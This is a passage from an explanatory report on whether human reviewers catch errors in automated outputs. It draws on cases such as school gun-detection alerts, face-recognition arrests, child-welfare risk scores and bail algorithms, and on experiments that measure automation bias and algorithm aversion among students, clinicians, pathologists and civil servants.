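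The district's reviewers then correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not notice the cancellation until police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general's report, which The Baltimore Banner quotes at length, found that 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

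Principals received these alerts for information only and were not meant to decide whether a threat was real. But nothing stopped one principal from reporting a cancelled alert, and the district's procedures let that alert reach police as a possible live threat. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported that the inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. A police official had helped cancel this alert, but the precinct still sent officers.

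The simple formula for wrong outcomes assumes that every correction an operator makes takes effect. If reviewers catch 99% of false alerts but only 95% of their cancellations reach everyone who might act, the system stops about 94% of false alerts. More careful review could raise that by at most one percentage point, whereas removing cancelled alerts from every phone could raise it by about five.

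The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but had no attendance logs to prove it.

### "A person always reviews it"

After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The company's point was that the software detects a possible threat and people then decide what to do. Police departments make a similar argument when they say a face match is only a lead. By this reasoning, a wrong output carries little risk if a person reviews every one.

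Baltimore County provides some of the best evidence for this defence. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. Some of the rest were replica guns or objects worth inspecting, so not all of these flags were mistakes. But without review, the district could have sent armed officers to schools unnecessarily thousands of times.

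Omnilert could reduce false alerts by making its software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more real guns. The company faces a lawsuit in Tennessee alleging that it failed to detect a handgun before a fatal school shooting in January 2025. Human review lets a deployer keep a sensitive system, which is an advantage if the review works.

In the face recognition cases, human review often did not catch the false match. The reviewers were judging a resemblance that the software had already selected, and they sometimes did not know that the name came from a match. Written warnings did not protect Gatlin. The Kentucky police department that arrested Osorio also had a policy against identifying anyone by a match alone, according to his lawsuit. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case against the detective, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only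 on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Some commentators take these failures as evidence that the software is not the problem. Biometric Update blamed lax police work and cited a policing expert who said that face recognition performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. Police often have grainy or partly covered images, so those results are weak evidence of how the software performed in the searches that went wrong.

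Kimberlee Williams's arrest depended on both the false match and the poor investigation. Without the match, Maryland detectives would have had no reason to look for a grandmother in Oklahoma, but she would probably not have been arrested if they had properly checked her whereabouts. Better software would produce fewer false matches, but it cannot find a culprit who is missing from the database, and it will still list innocent people who look similar. Investigating a match is therefore a more dependable way to prevent a wrongful arrest than improving the software, as long as police do it.

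### Searches and errors that nobody counts

No national count of face recognition searches exists, so nobody can turn the fifteen wrongful arrests into a rate, but a rough estimate is possible for Detroit. Police there ran 136 searches in 2021, their busiest year, and 100 in 2023. False matches from 2019 to 2023 led to three known wrongful arrests. If police never ran more than 136 searches a year, they ran at most 680 in those five years, so at least one in about 230 led to a known wrongful arrest. The rate per arrest would be higher, because many searches lead to no arrest. Detroit has more known cases than any other police department on the ACLU's list, so its rate may not be typical.

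The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain. The Post found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used face recognition. Someone who does not know about a match cannot challenge it, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted.

The known cases, like incident reports, leave out false matches that a detective checked and dropped, so they cannot show how often police skip the basic checks.

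## Experiments on how people respond to wrong outputs

Police files seldom show how often people catch wrong outputs, but experimenters can measure this by using cases with known answers. Participants typically judge some cases alone and others with advice from a system, some of it deliberately wrong. The experimenter counts how often participants follow the wrong advice and compares their accuracy with and without it. The comparison is necessary because someone who agrees with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone.

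Experiments also need to count how often people reject correct advice. A doctor who always ignored the system would never follow wrong advice, so she would look like a perfect reviewer if the experiment counted only that error. In the formula for wrong outcomes, the two counts correspond roughly to c, the share of wrong outputs that an operator corrects, and w, the share of right outputs that an operator spoils.

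### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives detailed results. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map, which happened 100 times in all.

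Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

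The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so excessive trust in it does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which fits the distinction Ibrahim and colleagues draw between trusting a system and relying on it.

The aid still helped the students overall:

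| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about eleven correct responses and prevented about six others. If the students had behaved the same way, an aid that failed on more than about 20% of events would have done more harm than good.

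Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire to professional pilots. The pilots had five other indicators they could check for a fire and had just been reminded of them. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check outputs.

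In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This counts against assuming that a second reviewer will catch what the first misses. But the paired students shared a screen, unlike the listeners in the English-test case, and each may have left the checking to the other.

### Doctors with biased software

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of those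 six, the predictions came from a systematically biased version of the model.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding image-based explanations of the predictions did not significantly reduce this drop.

This is strong evidence that wrong outputs cause wrong decisions, because the experimenters controlled which predictions the clinicians saw. The same clinicians became more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other, so carelessness or poor training cannot explain the difference.

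Each biased prediction reduced diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as each standard prediction improved it, but the overall effect depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a hospital uses such a model for 10,000 patients, and clinicians respond as they did in the experiment. If 1% of the predictions are biased, the hospital gains about 287 correct diagnoses from the standard predictions and loses about 11 from the biased ones. If 30% are biased, it gains 203 and loses 339. The gains and losses balance when about 20% of predictions are biased, which is about the same as for the students, though this is probably a coincidence.

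### Advice from language models

Language models can present a wrong answer in fluent prose with reasons, which could make it harder to spot than a wrong number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The experimenters left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

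Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had training in its weaknesses and other sources to hand. But the trial in Pakistan had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than no recommendations at all. (A later trial with 72 physicians tested a nudge meant to reduce this kind of error.)

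In a larger study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted both acceptances and rejections of language-model advice. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. After answering alone, each physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites medical sources, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

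The most informative cases are those in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| First answers | Cases | Physician took CORA's answer | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) | 61 (36%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 17 (35%) | 31 (65%) |

The physicians rejected correct advice about as often as they accepted wrong advice (36% and 35%). When CORA and the physicians disagreed, CORA was right far more often than wrong, so they lost 61 correct answers by rejecting its advice and only 17 by accepting it. A study that tested only for automation bias would have found it but missed the larger loss from rejected correct advice.

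CORA's citations seem to have influenced the physicians both when its advice was wrong and when it was right. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When CORA was right, an apparently supportive citation raised acceptance of its advice from 34% to 77%.

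Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians were supposed to judge the citations separately from the answer, but those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result is worrying for any deployer that counts on references to help staff check outputs. A reference can look relevant without supporting the answer, and staff would have to read it closely to notice.

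In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians working with one type of language model trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. The study did not record what they would have done for a patient.

### Anchoring on a number

People who receive a number as advice can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Psychologists call it anchoring when a piece of information, often the first that someone sees, disproportionately influences their judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists.

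The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they saw the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimate for each. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors. These were real errors that the model made because many of the images differed from those in its training data.

On average, the experts' final estimates gave almost as much weight to the model's figure (0.44) as to their own earlier one (0.55). If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells and the model's figure is 40%, the final estimate might be about 30%. This can matter for treatment, because one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation.

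Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice is right when the advice is sound and independent of one's own view. For example, two people who each guess the number of sweets in a jar will usually do better by averaging their guesses. The better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved towards poor estimates, though less than towards good ones.

In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, experts moved their estimate across the 25% line to the model's side. This corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 right ones wrong, so by that measure the model made the experts slightly worse. Yet their estimates moved closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Both results can be true because many small improvements far from the 25% line may accompany a few serious errors near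 it. Errors near the line matter more to a hospital that uses the estimate to choose a test.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the model. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and an expert who repeats the task after two weeks may well give a different answer. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the model's influence from this ordinary variation.

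Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They note that earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is low partly because most of the 560 estimates could not have changed from right to wrong on the model's advice, since either the model was correct or the expert was already wrong. Calculated the same way, the rate in the dermatology experiment would be about 2% (17 of 736), although its physicians gave way in 35% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted a right answer. A deployer who wants to know how well staff will catch faults needs the rate for those cases.

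### Expertise and time pressure

Pathologists with more experience relied less on the model. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely. The average was about 0.5, and the estimated difference between someone with under five years of experience and someone with over 15 was about 0.18. Only two participants had under five years, so the estimate is rough. Experts who were more confident in their unaided answers also tended to rely less on the model, while those who were more confident when using it tended to rely on it more.

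Experts who rely less on a system's advice make better decisions only if they can tell good advice from bad. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) mentions a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result. If an agency assigns its most experienced staff to review outputs, they may therefore accept fewer wrong ones but reject more correct ones.

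Some people are also better at a task than others, whatever their experience. In a 2026 study of face matching, David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements with those of six facial recognition systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that the people who scored highest on the test agreed most with the algorithms. Dobolyi said that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations should measure how good each reviewer is.

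The study measured agreement, so it does not show how often people accept a false match. Strong recognisers may agree with the software because both are usually right, but they might also mistake the same lookalikes for matches. If so, a police force that chose its best recognisers as reviewers would catch more poor matches but could still miss the close resemblances that led to the known wrongful arrests. Testing reviewers on false matches that the software had actually produced would show whether they make the same mistakes.

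In the pathology experiment, the experts assessed half of the images under time pressure, with a ten-second countdown on the screen. They changed correct judgements to wrong ones 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Their reliance on the model was also higher under time pressure, at 0.54 compared with 0.48. With only 19 cases in each condition, the difference in the size of the errors could be partly chance, but the increase in reliance is based on many more estimates and was statistically significant.

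Other research has not found a consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. They also point out that a countdown imperfectly imitates clinical work, where the pressure comes from a long queue of cases. A caseworker with 80 files to clear by Friday can save time on an easy case and spend it on a hard one, which the pathologists could not do. The caseworker may also get tired while working through the files.

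### When people reject good advice

People often prefer their own guesses to those of a good statistical model, which suggests that they don't generally defer to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 2,300 participants in total. In the first, students predicted how well real business school applicants had later performed, and could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their payment. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment.

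Participants who had seen the model's forecasts and the true results, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it than participants who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that these experiments tested only how people react after seeing an algorithm err, but that later authors have cited them as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. It argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. According to Rosbach and colleagues, its participants moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, whereas people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from other people.

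The two findings are compatible if people start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. If so, how staff treat a system depends partly on what they hear about its errors. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the model was right, but a benefits officer who stops a payment because of a false match may never hear that the claimant was honest, and so has less reason to become wary. Algorithm aversion may therefore be more common in jobs with quick feedback, and over-reliance in jobs without it, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

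Trials with doctors also suggest that people leave good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several such trials, reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* also covers, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it did not reliably beat the AI alone.

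One possible reason is that the physicians rejected correct answers. They may also have asked the model poor questions or never shown it the relevant facts. Results also vary with the task. Sebin and Sebin mention a 2026 meta-analysis which found, with substantial uncertainty, that some tasks may benefit from people and language models working together. GPT-4 is now an old model, so results may differ with newer ones.

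### Civil servants and stereotypes

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), the best test of automation bias in public administration, found no such bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

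Half of the participants heard that the score came from an algorithm, and the other half that it came from human consultants. This separates automation bias from a general willingness to follow expert advice, which most earlier experiments had not done. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
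|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. That experiment took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and one in three participants cited the affair when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not significant. These results fit what Dietvorst and colleagues found, although their participants had seen a few bad forecasts rather than a national scandal.

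The Dutch participants resisted the score, whereas Skitka's students obeyed many wrong instructions. A simple explanation is that the contrary evidence was much easier to see in the Dutch experiments. A short written evaluation stood beside each score, while the students had to look away from a moving target to check a gauge. Offices also vary in how easily staff can see contrary evidence, and a caseworker who has to request a payslip and wait a week for it is more like the students. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest instead that people in aviation and healthcare have grown used to reliable automation, whereas their Dutch participants had little experience of algorithms. But Skitka's students had used their aid for only about an hour.

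The task in the Dutch experiments also had no correct answer. The researchers told participants that the score predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy, and around nine in ten still went against it. If the score was that accurate, many of them may have been wrong to reject it. The results show that participants gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than a consultant's, but they cannot show whether either got the right amount.

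The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. Their analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% of these participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

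The difference is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes participants who had not read the task properly. Most of the difference also came from the human consultants' scores. With those scores, the share of participants who dismissed the teacher rose from 6.2% to 12.9% when she had a Moroccan name, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% with the algorithm's scores. The gap between these two increases could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that people treat the two sources differently, but it offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

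The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often than the one with the Dutch name, by 5.0% to 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits affair had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. They also accept that participants may have wanted to look fair, particularly since the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. These explanations are hard to separate in an experiment, because civil servants would give the same answer whether they had become more careful or only wanted to look fair.

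Some American experiments do point to selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe work by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm's score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. If judges and officers behave the same way, human review could make an unbiased system's results unequal, because reviewers would correct mistakes about some people more often than mistakes about others.

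### From the laboratory to the office

An experiment can show that wrong advice changes decisions, but people at work may follow it at a different rate than participants do. To get enough data in an hour, researchers plant errors much more often than a working system should make them. The students' aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the Pakistani physicians got flawed advice for half of their patients. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that people would catch a smaller share of wrong outputs at work, where errors are rarer.

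Other differences could push the rate the other way. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could not examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed a wrong prediction. They also knew that their mistakes would not harm a patient. Supervision could raise or lower the rate. Doctors have more reason to check outputs if their hospital discusses missed diagnoses every week, and agency staff have less reason to check if their agency counts the cases they close.

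Experiments also usually measure only the decision, not its consequences. Sebin and Sebin report that reviewers judged a language model's recommendation actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics. The recommendation appeared in the final record in 67 of those 115 cases (58%), a high rate of acceptance for real clinical work. However, a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

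## Records of how often staff depart from outputs, and whether they are right

An agency's software usually records whether staff accepted an output or changed it. The override rate is the share of outputs they changed or rejected. Unlike an experimenter, an agency seldom knows which of its outputs were wrong.

Known rates at which staff depart from outputs range from under 1% to more than 90%. One of the lowest is from Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories. Early statistics indicated that staff changed the category in just under 1 in 100 cases (AlgorithmWatch, *Poland*). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went against about a third of their system's strongest flags. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023)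 found that bail judges in a large US city rejected 12% of recommendations to release a defendant before trial and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

The table adds the English-test voice matches and the gun alerts from Baltimore County's schools, where people also rejected outputs in large numbers.

| Output | Place and period | Number of outputs | Staff departed from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
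| Category of job seeker | Poland, early years of a 2014–2019 scheme | Not published with the rate | Just under 1% | AlgorithmWatch |
| Recommendation to release | US city, 2016–2020 | About 31,800 | 12% | Angelova and colleagues |
| "Mandatory" child-welfare flag | Allegheny County, US, 2016–2017 | Part of 11,802 referrals | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Voice match in an English test | UK and overseas, 2014 | 58,464 | 42% | National Audit Office |
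| Recommendation to detain | US city, 2016–2020 | About 6,100 | 54% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Possible gun on a school camera | Baltimore County, US, up to 2025 | Not published with the rate | 96% | Matthews |

These percentages don't all measure the same act. A judge who rejects a recommendation has decided what happens to the defendant, but the voice listeners' 42% includes matches they had only some doubt about.

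Rates can also mislead about numbers of people. The judges overruled the algorithm against roughly 3,800 defendants and in favour of roughly 3,300, although they overruled only 12% of its recommendations for release and 54% of the others. The first group is larger because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

How often staff depart from outputs depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. In Poland, the computer's category stood unless an adviser changed it, and advisers had to give a reason only for changes. By contrast, the company employed staff to monitor Baltimore County's cameras and reject false alerts before a school heard of them.

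The usual practice in a workplace can also act as a default. The law in the American city directs judges to release most defendants, so a recommendation to release matches what a judge would normally do, while following a recommendation to detain means making an exception. This may explain part of the gap between 12% and 54%.

Overriding an output also takes the operator time or causes trouble with managers, as in the Polish offices. But requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't make overrides rare if supervisors are willing to give it. In Allegheny County, workers needed that approval to reject a mandatory flag, and they still rejected a third of these flags.

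Kentucky's courts provide better evidence that the consequences staff face for a decision matter, because the recommendation changed there while the information stayed much the same. Judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research. From then on they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can cite it in their defence.

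Elections also seem to affect how often judges depart from recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the numbers of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. A court administrator who watched only the override rate might have mistaken this for growing trust in the algorithm.

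Clinicians dismiss many of the alerts in hospital software, and the number of interruptions affects how often they do. Sebin and Sebin cite research in which acceptance fell as notifications were repeated, and in which doctors responded less to a computer's prompts as a series of colonoscopies went on. If a doctor gets 50 alerts in a shift and two of them matter, spending 20 seconds on each would take about 17 minutes, nearly all of it on alerts that change nothing. Dismissing them all unread would be quicker and would be right 48 times out of 50.

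The dismissal rate can also rise because a system produces more false alerts. Sebin and Sebin mention a prediction model, used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration, whose false positives increased over time. Staff who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed more and more of them. The rate can also fall without anyone becoming more careful, because a hospital can have someone else filter alerts before they reach doctors.

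Some overrides never enter the record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study the Polish offices. They found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it, but sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. Staff could do this during the computer-based interview. According to AlgorithmWatch, they had to fit a job seeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 options, and the answers fed into the score. If an adviser picked an option because it led to the category she wanted, she had in effect overruled the system, but the software would record that she agreed with it. The true rate of departure in Poland was therefore probably above 1%, by an unknown amount.

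### What a rate can and cannot show

In the notation of the formula for wrong outcomes, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that staff correct, and w the share of right outputs that they spoil. The override rate, assuming that every override of a wrong output puts it right, is:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

Very different values of c and w can give the same override rate. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and staff in each office override 100 outputs, a rate of 1%. In the first office, staff override exactly the 100 wrong outputs, so every outcome is correct. In the second, they choose at random, so they correct one wrong output and overturn 99 correct ones, which leaves 198 wrong outcomes.

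A high override rate also doesn't show whether staff were right. If 50 of 1,000 alerts matter and two doctors each dismiss 900, one may have acted on all 50 and the other on only five.

A low override rate becomes informative once someone has independently estimated how many outputs are wrong. Staff who override 1% of outputs cannot have corrected more than 1% of them, so if 5% are wrong, they have missed at least four-fifths of the errors. An auditor could estimate this minimum by checking a random sample of a few hundred cases, without knowing why staff agreed with the outputs.

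In Poland, it would have been hard to judge whether staff were right to depart from an output, because there was no clear standard for a correct category. The ministry chose the formula's cut-off points so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle category, without statistically analysing what they needed. Many job centres were dissatisfied despite the low rate of departures. AlgorithmWatch reported that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

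When staff agree with an output, that doesn't prove it influenced them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Colorado that covered 207 reports of maltreatment. They found only two cases in which staff changed a decision because of a high score.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

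To learn whether staff override incorrect outputs, researchers have to know which outputs were incorrect. It would be unethical for an agency to deliberately show its staff false scores about children at risk, but staff in Allegheny County saw such scores because of a technical fault.

Workers on the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether each child will be the subject of another call and whether the child will be removed from the home. The tool scores each prediction from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

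After the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could be scored as if it had none. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that should have been displayed and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made, up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, since workers had no choice in those cases.

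Workers were somewhat more likely to override a mandatory flag when it was wrong. They chose not to send 43% of wrongly flagged calls for investigation, compared with 34% of all flagged calls. They still sent the other 57% of wrongly flagged calls for investigation. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, as workers sent about 45% of all calls in the study for investigation.

Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate as when the flag appeared correctly.

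The workers did take some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of calls they investigated barely changed, probably because the county can only make a limited number of visits, so the tool changed which families were visited.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They heard the call themselves, and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where it was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired since then might rely more heavily on the score, which the study could not test.

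The same researchers re-examined the episode in a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Using a somewhat different sample and allowing for the type of allegation and the individual worker, they again found that workers avoided errors of omission. But they also found signs of a slight automation bias when a mandatory flag appeared by mistake. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these calls than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations less often led to services. The sample included only 41 calls with a mistaken flag, too few to establish whether the bias was real.

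Fogliato and colleagues also point out that the fault depended partly on the characteristics of the case. Families with underestimated scores may therefore have been in more trouble than their scores indicated, in ways that a worker could hear on the phone. The workers may have reacted to a worrying call without noticing that the score was wrong. That would protect the child just as well, but it gives less assurance that workers would correct for a fault when nothing in the call sounded worrying. Many of the errors were also mild. Most of the calls that wrongly lacked a mandatory flag still had fairly high scores, and only about 10% were off by more than five points.

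The study's measure of success, whether a family receives services, is also incomplete because the result is known only if a worker sends someone to visit. If a worker wrongly dismissed a call, nobody went to the house, and the study has no outcome for that child.

### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about overrides. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and details the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns the pretrial officer noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

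A judge may override an algorithm because she wants more people released than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second reason tests how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

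The judge had kept some of those 80 in jail, so nobody can observe what they would have done outside. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. Defendants arrested at the same time and place came before whichever judge was on duty, more or less at random, so the behaviour of those judges' defendants indicates how the whole group would have behaved.

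An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

About 83% of defendants were released, so 2.4 points comes to roughly 750 extra people who missed court or were rearrested. Because the comparison keeps the number of releases fixed, the judges must also have jailed about 750 more people who would have done neither. These mistaken detentions are easy to overlook, because people in jail can't show that they would have come to court and avoided rearrest.

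The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a chief judge could not have identified these judges by comparing override rates. They resembled their colleagues in politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

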